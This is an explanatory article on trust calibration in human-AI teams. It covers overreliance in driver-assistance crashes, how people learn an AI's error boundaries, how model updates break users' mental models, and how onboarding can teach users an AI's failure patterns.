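# Trust calibration in human-AI teams: recognising when an AI system or its human partner is beyond its competence

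## Trust, reliance and the limits of a machine's competence

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do in the case at hand. It matters wherever people work with good but imperfect automation, such as an autopilot, a car that steers itself, software that reads medical scans, or a language model. People do best when they rely on the system where it is competent and step in where it is not. To do this, they need to know where its competence ends, which few systems make easy to see. They also need to be fit to step in, which they may not always be.

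Researchers in human factors, the study of how people use equipment, have worked on this problem since the 1980s. Most of the vocabulary comes from them and predates present-day AI.

### Trust and reliance

A widely used definition, from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), describes trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Vulnerability means that the person loses something if the agent fails. Reliance is the action that follows, either accepting the system's output or leaving it in control.

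Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance using a scheme from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often don't. An operator may trust an automatic controller but run the plant by hand because there is no time to engage it, or doubt the controller but use it because the workload leaves no choice. Using a controller despite such doubts can even be sensible. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies review of research needs, cites the argument that relying on a machine that is worse at a task than the person can be worthwhile if it frees the person for something more important.

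Other writers define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the act of relying itself. Lee and See object that such definitions mix the effect of trust with the effects of workload, self-confidence and other influences on behaviour. Researchers who count how often people accept a machine's answers are therefore measuring reliance, and can only infer trust. The National Academies committee complains that many studies treat the two as the same.

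### What well-matched trust looks like

Lee and See draw a graph with the machine's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Trust equals capability on the diagonal, exceeds it above the diagonal (overtrust) and falls short of it below (distrust). *Calibration*, in their narrow sense, is closeness to the diagonal.

*Resolution* is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Someone with poor resolution trusts a system that is right 60% of the time almost as much as one that is right 95% of the time. *Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A person with high functional specificity trusts each function or mode of a system on its own merits, rather than having a single attitude to the whole machine. With high temporal specificity, trust also rises and falls from moment to moment as conditions change what the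 machine can do. Trust needs all of these properties to match the machine's capability in a given case, because it can be right on average and still be wrong about the function in use at that moment.

People can build such trust from different kinds of information, which Lee and See group under performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation) and purpose (what its designers built it for). A driver who has only watched a car perform does not yet know how it will perform in other conditions. Someone could fill that gap by telling the driver what the car was built for.

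In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley call overreliance *misuse* and the neglect of useful automation *disuse*. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They illustrate disuse with paper mills where some operators rejected automatic controllers. In single decisions, overreliance means accepting a wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one.

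Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which multiply when designers ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose one case in 1,000 has a fault, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1% of healthy cases. It will sound about eleven times per 1,000 cases, and about ten of those alarms will be false. An operator may learn to ignore it because most of its alarms have been false. Parasuraman and Riley call it *abuse* when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people left working with it, which can lead to both misuse and disuse.

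### A crash outside the intended conditions

A system's competency envelope is the range of tasks and conditions in which it performs to the required standard. Makers of driving automation use a related official term, the operational design domain, for the conditions in which they intend a system to operate, such as road type, weather, speed and light.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes a fatal crash outside that domain in *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020). Before dawn on 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 was heading south on a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, at 69 mph in a 55 mph zone. The driver had switched on the adaptive cruise control 12.3 seconds before impact and the automatic steering 2.4 seconds later, which together put the car in Autopilot mode. A truck pulled out of a farm driveway and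 began crossing the highway at about 11 mph. For the last 7.7 seconds, the car detected no force from the driver's hands on the wheel. Neither the driver nor the car braked or swerved. The car went under the trailer, losing its roof, and the driver died.

Tesla had designed Autopilot for limited-access highways without cross traffic, and the owner's manual included that restriction. The five-mile stretch around the crash site had 34 side roads and driveways. Yet the software allowed a driver to engage Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. Tesla had not designed the car's collision warning or emergency braking for crossing vehicles either. At that speed, the car would have reminded the driver to hold the wheel only after about 25 seconds.

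The man drove this road to work every day and knew the car's controls, and his wife described him as vigilant when he used Autopilot. Functional specificity would have mattered here, because watching a car slow down behind other traffic every morning gives a driver good evidence about that function but none about how the car responds to a trailer lying across the road.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention "due to overreliance on automation". It listed Tesla's design and the lack of federal checks on such designs as contributing factors. The overreliance is partly an inference, because the investigators had records of speed, steering and braking but not of what the driver believed about cross traffic. They could therefore document his reliance far better than his trust.

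Tesla and the NTSB also disagreed about who was responsible for knowing the system's limits. After a similar crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the NTSB had asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla said during a later investigation that such limits do not apply to driver-assistance systems because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". The NTSB counters that people are poor at passively monitoring automation and that a car can detect what kind of road it is on.

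### Why average accuracy does not say when to step in

An example shows how much it helps to know where an AI system's competence ends. Suppose an AI system and a person judge the same 100 cases. The AI is 95% accurate on 80 routine cases and 40% accurate on the other 20, while the person is 75% accurate in both groups.

- The person alone gets 75 right.
- Always accepting the AI gives 76 + 8 = 84.
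- Leaving the routine cases to the AI and the other 20 to the person gives 76 + 15 = 91.

A team that scores 91% when the AI alone scores 84% and the person alone scores 75% shows complementarity, meaning that it outperforms both. Knowing only the two individual scores isn't enough to achieve this, because the person's best policy would then be to always accept the AI's answer, and the team would get seven fewer cases right in every hundred.

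Stepping in more often does not by itself improve the team's results. If the person takes over a share *h* of the hard cases and a share *f* of the routine ones, the expected number right is 84 + 7*h* − 16*f*. Taking over routine cases lowers the total because the AI is better at them, and there are four times as many of them as hard cases. A person who intervenes in a random fifth of all cases ends up with about 82. One who takes over every hard case but also half the routine ones gets 83, which is still worse than the 84 from accepting all the AI's answers. A general lowering of trust therefore makes the team worse, and the gain comes from telling hard cases from routine ones, which is resolution in Lee and See's sense.

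The example also depends on the person doing well on the cases the AI finds hard. If the person's accuracy on the 20 hard cases also fell to 40%, switching would again give 84, and knowing the boundary perfectly would gain nothing. The National Academies committee, quoting earlier work by Chiou and Lee, makes the general point that trust calibration does not matter when the performance of person and machine is highly correlated.

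### The machine's confidence is a separate matter

Many AI systems can attach a confidence figure to each answer. *Confidence calibration* means that these figures match the results, so that answers given a confidence of 80% are right 80% of the time. Trust calibration concerns the user's attitude rather than the system's figures. Either can be good when the other is bad. A user may ignore well-calibrated figures, or may learn to trust a machine just as far as it deserves even though it reports no confidence.

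*Discrimination* is how well the confidence figures separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever their average level. One way to measure it is to pick a right answer and a wrong answer at random and ask how often the right one has the higher confidence, counting ties as half. A score of 50% means the figures are no better than chance at telling the two apart. The table shows three ways the AI from the example could report its confidence. The last column assumes a person who takes the figures at face value and steps in whenever one falls below that person's own 75%.

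| Reporting style | Confidence on 80 routine cases | Confidence on 20 hard cases | Calibrated? | Discrimination | Team's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 84% | 84% | Yes | 50% | 84 |
| Graded | 95% | 40% | Yes | 83% | 91 |
| Inflated | 99% | 90% | No | 83% | 84 |

The flat figures are perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding when to step in, and experience with them won't change that. The inflated figures separate the cases as well as the graded ones do, but a person who believes them will never intervene. That fault is easier to fix, because once the person learns that this system is unreliable when it reports "90%", the team can reach 91.

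### Boundaries that are hard to guess

The manual stated Autopilot's restriction in a line, but drivers may never hear of other limits. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers a collision in San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024, when a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary car at about 75 mph and killed its driver. Above 65 mph, the Ford's cruise control does not slow down for stationary vehicles. Ford designed it this way to prevent sudden braking for signs or bridge supports that the sensors mistake for stopped cars, but did not mention the limit in the owner's manual. Ford had also approved that stretch of interstate for hands-free driving, so the system was beyond its competence on a road where drivers were allowed to use it. The omission from the manual may not have contributed to the crash, because the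 NTSB judged that the driver understood the system's limitations, and blamed distraction and overreliance.

Ford's engineers set the 65 mph limit and could have told drivers about it, but nobody sets the boundary of competence for a system that learns from data. A language model's abilities depend on its training and on the form of its input, and neither has much to do with how hard a task feels to a human. In 2024, popular language models could write working computer programs but still miscount the letters in a common word, partly because such models take in text as chunks that often span several letters, so their input doesn't directly show how a word is spelled. Researchers often call this kind of boundary jagged because the system fails at things people find easy and succeeds at things they find hard.

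Experience with other people is a poor guide to the limits of an AI system's competence. People expect a colleague who can write a program to be able to count letters. Lee and See observe that people respond to technology socially, and if they carry this expectation over to an AI system, an impressive answer to a hard question will raise their trust in its answers to easy ones, where trust may be least deserved. Conditions can also drift away from those of the training data, which the National Academies committee calls concept drift. A person who had correctly learned the limits of a system's competence may then find that those limits have changed.

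### Two estimates

The worked example assumes that the person is 75% accurate on everything, all day, but real partners' accuracy varies. In the San Antonio collision, the cruise control had reached its limit and only the driver could have prevented the crash. He was busy with the navigation screen, and his last glance at the road lasted 0.2 seconds.

A team needs to estimate both the machine's limits and the person's. Most research on trust has dealt with the machine's limits. Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust*, use the term *artificial trust* for a machine's trust in a person, and argue that teamwork needs trust to run both ways. In a commentary on military AI, *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023) recommend monitoring the operators as well as the AI, as many cars now monitor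 their drivers.

Handing hard cases to a tired person can produce more errors than leaving them with the machine, even when the machine gets most of them wrong. Suppose fatigue cuts the person's accuracy on the 20 hard cases from 75% to 35%. The person then gets 7 of them right, and adding the machine's 76 correct answers on the other cases gives a total of 83. The machine would have got 8 of the hard cases right, for a total of 84.

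## How people learn where an AI fails, and what an update does to that knowledge

In the worked example, someone had already sorted the AI's 100 cases into routine and hard ones. People who use a real system usually have to sort cases themselves, by watching the system succeed and fail. They build a *mental model*, a working picture of how the system behaves. The most useful part of this model is knowledge of the system's *error boundary*, the line between the inputs it handles correctly and those it gets wrong.

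### Learning one machine's mistakes

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used CAJA, an online game set on an assembly line, to study how people learn where an AI fails. Players label each passing object as defective or not, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They can accept Marvin's label or press a "compute" button, which always produces the right label but earns nothing. Accepting a right label earns 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one costs 16. The researchers generated the true labels at random, so players could learn when to doubt Marvin but not how to spot defects themselves. Marvin might, for example, get every small circle wrong and everything else right.

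Suppose Marvin is right 80% of the time, as it was at the start of some of the team's experiments. A player who accepts every label then earns nothing on average, because 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0. Computing everything also earns nothing. A player who knows the boundary perfectly accepts the 80% of labels that are right and computes the rest, which earns an average of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents an object. Luck aside, any money a player makes comes from knowing something about where Marvin fails. With these payoffs, accepting a label earns money on average only when Marvin's chance of being right on that object is above 80%.

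Players' earnings got closer to the best possible over the rounds. Bansal and colleagues traced one player's choices in a game where the AI, Marvin, failed on small circles. After losing money, she began to override Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its labels for small blue ones, which led to several more mistakes. She then learned to override it on the blue ones, made another mistake on a red one, and finally worked out that colour didn't matter. She made most of her mistakes in the first 45 rounds and ended up playing perfectly.

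Her first rule was too narrow. A player can also adopt a rule that is too broad, such as distrusting Marvin on all small objects. Suppose that half of all objects are small, and that small circles make up 20% of all objects, half of them red and half blue. Both players then earn more than someone who has learned nothing. The player with the narrow rule accepts a wrong label on every small blue circle, a tenth of all objects, and earns 3.2 − 1.6 = 1.6 cents an object. The player with the broad rule never accepts a wrong label but has to compute the label for half the objects, and earns 2 cents an object.

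### Simple and reliable boundaries

Players earned more when Marvin's mistakes followed one rule, such as "red squares", than when they followed two, such as "red squares or small circles". Earnings generally fell as objects gained more visible features, which increase the number of rules a player has to consider. Adding a condition to a single rule, however, raised earnings. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the mistakes becoming more specific. If Marvin fails only on small red circles, players can safely accept its labels on more objects.

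In other versions of the game, Marvin's mistakes were partly random. When it failed on 85% or 70% of the objects inside the boundary and never outside it, players found the boundary harder to learn but still improved. When it failed on 85% of the objects inside the boundary and 15% of those outside, players hardly improved, and the share making the right choice stayed near 50%.

The payoffs may explain part of that failure. Outside the boundary, Marvin was right 85% of the time, barely above the 80% at which accepting breaks even. Accepting there earned 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents when Marvin never failed outside the boundary. Players therefore had little to gain from learning the rule, and those who followed it still lost 16 cents about one in seven times they accepted.

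An AI's mistakes can also look random to a person who can't see the information they depend on. In the CAJA game, players see an object's shape, colour and size but not its contents, which the AI, Marvin, can use. If Marvin fails on certain contents, the player will see it succeed on one blue square and fail on the next. Similarly, doctors may not have seen test results that their software uses, and they may have information the software lacks, such as whether a patient takes the prescribed medicine.

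Results from CAJA probably overstate how well people learn where an AI fails. The researchers hired 25 online workers for each condition and discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove spam, which may also have removed some who tried but did badly. Players also found out immediately whether they had chosen well, whereas a doctor whose software predicts readmission within 30 days may have to wait a month.

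### Guessing from a single answer

Marvin does one job on objects with a handful of features, but people can ask a language model almost any question. They can't try them all, so they have to use the answers they have seen to guess how well it will do on the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the way people do this the *human generalisation function*. It takes a question and a model's answer to it, and returns a person's belief that the model will get another question right.

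Researchers asked people how likely a language model was to answer a given question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's estimate for the other, so the researchers concentrated on pairs where it was likely to.

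Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict whether seeing an AI's answer to one question would change people's beliefs about how it would do on another. It separated cases where beliefs changed from cases where they didn't with a discrimination of 81%, compared with 60% for a prediction based only on whether the answer was right. By its estimates, people are more likely to change their belief after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). They also take difficulty into account, as they would with a person. A right answer to an easy question has little effect on their expectations for a hard one, but a wrong answer to an easy question lowers those expectations.

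Language models often break this pattern. Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, correctly worked out an economic quantity but failed a basic arithmetic question. It also tracked the positions of players in a football team but failed an almost identical problem. In both cases, people who saw the right answer had become more confident that the model would get the other question right.

A more capable model can therefore do worse on the tasks people choose for it. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. After trying each, a user gives the first model only arithmetic but concludes that the second can do all mathematics. With ten questions of each type, the first model gets all 10 of its questions right, while the second gets 20 out of 30, missing those on single-variable calculus. Which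 model is better depends on the penalty for a mistake. At CAJA's rates, the first earns 40 cents and the second loses 80, but if a wrong answer cost only 1 cent, the second would earn 70.

The researchers looked for this effect in eight real models, using BERT to estimate what people would believe. They scored how well those beliefs matched each model's results, giving wrong answers more weight for users who need to be surer before relying on a model. For a user who needs only 50% confidence, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. For a user who needs 99%, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379. Alpaca 7B, one of the weakest of the eight, scored highest, at 0.392. At the 99% level, the score depends almost entirely on whether people doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong. A model that gives more right answers makes people more confident in it, including on questions it can't answer.

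This evidence is weaker than the argument. The gap at 99% is small, the researchers estimated it from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and nobody in the study handed work to a model. GPT-4 still came first at 90%, which is stricter than CAJA's 80%, so more capable models fell behind only when mistakes were extremely serious.

### Odd errors and unclear ones

If people expect a machine to find the same tasks hard as they do, its failures on easy tasks should put them off more than its failures on hard ones. In earlier experiments, people judged a model to be less accurate when its mistakes were on easy tasks. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether people also use such a model less.

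Researchers showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward each time it succeeded. The researchers drew a random price for each diagram, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under these rules, people do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them.

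The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. People who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Errors reduced use, but bids fell by 6 cents between one error and five, rather than the 20 cents expected from the success rate alone. Participants had to write their own prompts, and doubts about writing them may have kept the higher bids down.

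Participants bid 23 cents on average after the tool made errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid significantly less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five errors on hard ones. That result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs a fresh test.

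Average bids measure how much people want to rely on a tool overall, but not whether they would use it for the right diagrams. Someone who has learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid low for those and high for complex ones, and could have the same average bid as someone who has learned the opposite.

Anthis and colleagues explain their result with two properties of a boundary. *Alignment* is how well it matches what the user already expects, and *clarity* is how certain the user can be about where it lies. A calculator is very unlike a person, because it is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else, but people know this and rely on calculators without hesitation. In the experiment, both kinds of error were easy to see. The diagrams appeared in rough order of difficulty, so the failures clustered at one end. The researchers suspect that an unclear boundary would reduce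 use more than one that users don't expect, but have not yet tested this.

The distinction helps reconcile the other results. Nobody would expect a machine to have trouble with small circles in particular, but CAJA's players learned that it did because the pattern was clear and they had many rounds to find it. The people in the survey by Vafa and colleagues saw a single answer and had only their expectations to rely on. Alignment matters most when people have seen little of a system, since with enough experience they can learn an odd boundary if it is clear.

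### Steering around a planted failure

Experience alone does not always teach people where an AI fails, even when its failures follow a consistent pattern. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes a study from an explainable AI programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Players defended a base in a small custom version of the strategy game StarCraft 2, and could hand some of their troops to an AI helper. The researchers had planted failures in the helper so that it performed badly in about a third of the attacks. In one of these failures, whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines, the helper stopped shooting and walked towards the enemy.

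Without explanations, players' mental models and scores did not improve significantly. Both improved after players worked through replays with explanations of what had led to each of the helper's actions. Players became better at choosing when to use the helper, and many also used their own troops to lure enemies out of the bottom left quarter to prevent the failure. Knowing an AI's error boundary can therefore be more useful than knowing when to take over, because the person may be able to keep the AI away from cases it can't handle.

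The players held firm beliefs that could keep them from accepting the explanations. All of them had 50 to 100 hours of experience with StarCraft 2, whose commercial AI opponents are much more consistent than the helper. In pilot tests, some saw a few failures, decided that the helper was terrible and were reluctant to use it. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail in that way. Some described the helper as if it were a person, for example as being scared of big enemies. To counter these beliefs, the researchers led players through a tutorial, had them read explanations aloud and showed them contrasting examples of good and bad play. The improvement therefore reflects a good deal of coaching as well as the explanations.

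Results like these are hard to compare because each team measured something different. Bansal and colleagues inferred what players knew from their choices, Vafa and colleagues asked for probabilities, and Anthis and colleagues collected bids. In a workshop proposal, *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) see this as a general problem in the field. They add that mental models may be harder to form, and to study, when AI systems act on a user's behalf. For instance, a user who wrongly believes that a coding agent can't read the files that version control ignores may unknowingly send sensitive data to another company.

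### What an update does

Users learn the limits of a particular version of a system. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) describe a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will soon be back in hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. For every 1,000 patients, the software now makes 20 errors instead of 50. But the doctor may have been catching many of the 50, and has no reason to look for new errors among elderly patients.

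The researchers call an update compatible with a user's mental model if the new version is right in every case where the user correctly trusted the old one. A developer with many users can't track what each of them has learned, so the *compatibility score* compares only the two versions:

*C* = (cases both versions get right) ÷ (cases the old version gets right)

A score of 1 means that the update has introduced no new errors. Ordinary training does nothing to encourage this. It minimises a loss, *L*, which grows as the model gives a lower probability to the right answer, and which takes no account of earlier versions. Bansal and colleagues add a second term, *D*, which they call dissonance. It equals *L* in cases that the old version got right and zero in all others:

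total loss = *L* + λ*D*

The developer chooses λ. If the new version gives the right answer a probability of 30%, the ordinary loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.2. With λ = 0.5, that loss rises to 1.8 if the old version got the case right.

This example uses CAJA's payoffs to show the effect of the extra term. The old version gets 80 of 100 objects right, and the player knows which ones. Update A fixes five of the 20 errors and adds none. Update B fixes all 20 but adds ten new ones.

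| Version | Objects right | Compatibility | Earnings if the player keeps to the old boundary | Earnings once the player knows the new boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 | – | 320 cents | – |
| Update A | 85 | 80/80 = 1 | 320 cents | 340 cents |
| Update B | 90 | 70/80 = 0.875 | 120 cents | 360 cents |

B is better if only the number of errors matters, because it makes 10 to A's 15. If each new error counts 1 + λ times, B's total becomes 10 + 10λ, and A is the better choice for any λ above 0.5. B is still better for a player who has relearned the boundary, but if relearning took 100 objects, B would be 200 cents behind A by then. It would gain only 20 cents on A with every 100 objects afterwards, so it would need another 1,000 objects to catch up.

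Bansal and colleagues tested this with people in a 150-round game, raising the accuracy of the game's AI, Marvin, from 80% to 85% after round 75. For some players, the update only removed errors. Marvin might, for example, go from failing on all blue squares to failing only on small ones. These players earned more than they would have without an update. For others, the update introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right, and these players earned less than if Marvin had stayed at 80%. Their results dipped after the update, then settled as they learned where Marvin now failed.

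The payoffs made this outcome likely. A player who knows exactly when the AI is wrong earns an average of 3.4 cents per object when the AI is 85% accurate and 3.2 cents when it is 80% accurate. Over the remaining 75 rounds, an expert player could therefore gain at most 15 cents from the update, while accepting a single new error cost 16 cents. An incompatible update could still be worthwhile where mistakes do less harm or people have longer to adjust.

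To measure how compatible updates are when nobody aims for compatibility, the researchers trained models for three prediction tasks on 200 examples, then retrained them on 5,000. The table shows the models' discrimination before and after the update, and the update's compatibility.

| Prediction | Logistic regression: discrimination | Logistic regression: compatibility | Neural network: discrimination | Neural network: compatibility |
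|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 68% → 72% | 0.72 | 59% → 73% | 0.53 |
| Failure to repay a loan | 72% → 77% | 0.66 | 70% → 80% | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | 68% → 77% | 0.40 | 71% → 84% | 0.76 |

The lowest score, 0.40, means that the better model got wrong 60% of the cases the weaker one had got right. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because a model trained on 200 examples will have got some cases right by luck, and few real updates involve such a large increase in data. A large improvement can be compatible, as with the neural network for hospital deaths, which improved by 13 percentage points and had the highest compatibility of all. By adding the dissonance term to logistic regression, the researchers could raise compatibility somewhat with little loss of performance, but raising it further reduced performance more.

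### New versions of language models

Developers of language models release new versions every few months, and these get some questions wrong that the old versions got right. Researchers call each such loss a *negative flip*. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's right answers that the new one gets wrong, or 1 − *C*. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured flips in six updates of open models, all of which raised average accuracy, by between 4 and 29 percentage points. In one flip, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. On a set of 164 short programming problems, the old versions in the five main updates solved between 43 and 125, and each new version failed on 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved, so each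 update lost at least 8% of the old version's solutions.

Flips would do less harm if software could warn users about them. Sheng and Lu tried to predict them from the new version's confidence and from differences between the two versions' probabilities, but no signal worked best in every case. Confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions, while comparing the versions helped more often on programs. They also sent the 10% of questions judged most at risk back to the old version. In one case, this caught 29% of the flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In two others, it brought no clear gain, because the old version got some questions wrong that the new one would have got right.

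These were small models from 2023 to 2025, but more recent commercial ones have the same problem. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) used the same prompts to have successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama grade how well a passage answers a search query, from 0 to 3. They compared the grades with human ones and found that newer versions were not consistently better. Moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash lost 2.3% of judgements that had been correct, while moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini lost 28.0%.

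Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0% as a share of the older model's correct judgements, but their accuracy figures imply that it is a share of all judgements. GPT-4o Mini matched the human grade 56% to 60% of the time, so losing 28% of those matches would lower accuracy by at most 17 percentage points, but accuracy fell by more than 20. The update therefore lost nearly half of the correct judgements, which gives a compatibility score of about 0.5. The same calculation gives about 0.95 for the Gemini update. A minor update may thus leave most of what users know intact, while a new generation can overturn much of it.

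The damage also depended on the prompt. When a second prompt made the models work through a list of questions about each passage, the same GPT update lost only 11.5% of judgements and raised overall accuracy. A user's knowledge of a model's limits may therefore apply only to a particular way of prompting it.

Neither study included people working with the models, so it is unclear how many of the new errors users would have noticed. New errors do the most harm where users have stopped checking, and counting flips does not identify those cases.

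*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lists several ways developers can reduce flips: training the new version to imitate the old one, combining several models, and limiting the flip rate during training. Its own method leaves the answering model unchanged and adds only the option of declining to answer, so the system may withhold a right answer but never replaces it with a wrong one. People who use a model through a company's servers can't do any of this. Yu and colleagues advise them to recheck their prompts against human judgements after every update.

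## Teaching people an AI's failure patterns before they use it

Players of the CAJA game had to lose money to find out where Marvin failed. Developers usually know many of a model's mistakes before anyone uses it, because they test it on questions with known answers. Several research teams have tried turning these results into a short course for new users, often called *onboarding*.

### From test results to a lesson

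Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, describe the usual procedure for teaching failure patterns. Developers sort a model's answers into right and wrong, then look for groups of similar questions on which it often fails. A language model describes each group in a phrase, such as "linear equations in one variable". The phrase becomes a guideline, in this case not to use the model for such equations. Learners practise applying the guideline with feedback, then take a test.

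People can remember only a few guidelines, so developers have to choose which groups to teach. Stringham and colleagues propose two measures:

*coverage* = wrong answers in the group ÷ all the model's wrong answers

*error ratio* = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

Suppose a model answers 1,000 school maths questions and gets 200 wrong.

| Group | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
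|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding fractions | 60 | 30 | 60/200 = 30% | 60/30 = 2 |
| Adding fractions with denominators above 20 | 9 | 1 | 9/200 = 4.5% | 9/1 = 9 |
| Any problem with more than one step | 160 | 320 | 160/200 = 80% | 160/320 = 0.5 |

An error ratio of 2 means two wrong answers for every right one, so the model fails on 67% of the group. The guideline about adding fractions is probably the best of the three to teach, because the one about large denominators is almost always correct but prevents only nine errors, and the one about problems with several steps would lead people to distrust 320 right answers.

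Stringham and colleagues count a group as worth teaching if its error ratio (wrong answers divided by right ones) is at least 0.5, or one wrong answer in three, but add that doctors might want a warning at 0.33. Payoffs can help to set the threshold. If accepting a right answer earns *g*, accepting a wrong one loses *c* and not using the model earns nothing, people should stop using it on any group with an error ratio above *g*/*c*. In CAJA, *g*/*c* is 4/16 = 0.25, which corresponds to the 80% accuracy at which players broke even.

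### Teaching by example

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, used a theory of how people generalise to choose teaching examples. In this theory, a new user already has a habit of relying on the AI or ignoring it. After studying an example, the user applies its lesson to cases that seem similar enough and otherwise keeps to the old habit. A computer can use this theory to choose examples one at a time, always adding the one that most reduces the team's errors. The researchers proved that this method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the error reduction from the best possible set, provided learners never apply a lesson to cases where it is wrong.

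Simulated learners who followed the theory exactly needed only four examples to raise their accuracy at labelling images from 91.0% to 96.3%. Perfect choices would have given 97.9%.

Real learners did much worse. The researchers asked 150 online workers, in three groups of 50, to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and let them hand any question to an AI. The passages covered 11 topics, including soccer and music, and the researchers built the AI to be always right on some topics and always wrong on the others. One group studied nine examples. For each, they answered the question, found out whether they and the AI were right, looked at two contrasting examples and wrote down a rule.

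Only 25 of these 50 workers wrote the right rules. Some of the others wrote rules that were too broad, such as "AI is good at people" when the topic was musicians. The 25 with the right rules averaged 62.8 on a 100-point score for how closely answers matched the correct ones, and the rest averaged 53.5. The whole group averaged 58.2, about the same as workers who had no lessons, who averaged 57.6. The comparison put the taught group at a disadvantage, because the untaught workers could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

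The gap between 62.8 and 53.5 may partly reflect differences between the workers, since careful people probably write better rules and also answer more questions correctly. Workers who knew the right rules also did not always follow them. The AI was right on 7 of each worker's 15 test questions, so someone handing over questions at random would score about 47 on those questions. The workers with the right rules scored only 53 on the questions they handed over, though their rules covered 9 of the 11 topics.

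### Writing the rules for the learner

Because half the learners had written poor rules, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, had software write them instead. They recorded 25 people doing a task with and without the AI to find out how accurate people were and when they already relied on it. An algorithm then mapped the cases so that similar ones lay close together, and searched for regions where a single instruction, "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would correct many of the errors caused by people's existing habits. A rule telling people to ignore the AI on some type of case adds nothing if they already do so.

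A language model then described each neighbourhood, given 15 examples from inside it and five from outside. The software found the outside case that fitted the description best and the inside case that fitted it worst, added both to the examples and had the model revise its description. The outside examples made the descriptions more precise. In one test, where every image in a group contained an apple, the model described the group as "fruit" without outside examples and "apple" with them.

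All participants who worked with the AI first read a card listing its training data and its accuracy on various kinds of case. Those who also took the lessons worked through an example of each rule, then saw the rule, the accuracy of people and AI where it applied, and more examples. They repeated any lesson they had got wrong. One task was to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. The other was to answer multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark with the help of GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022.

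| Accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |

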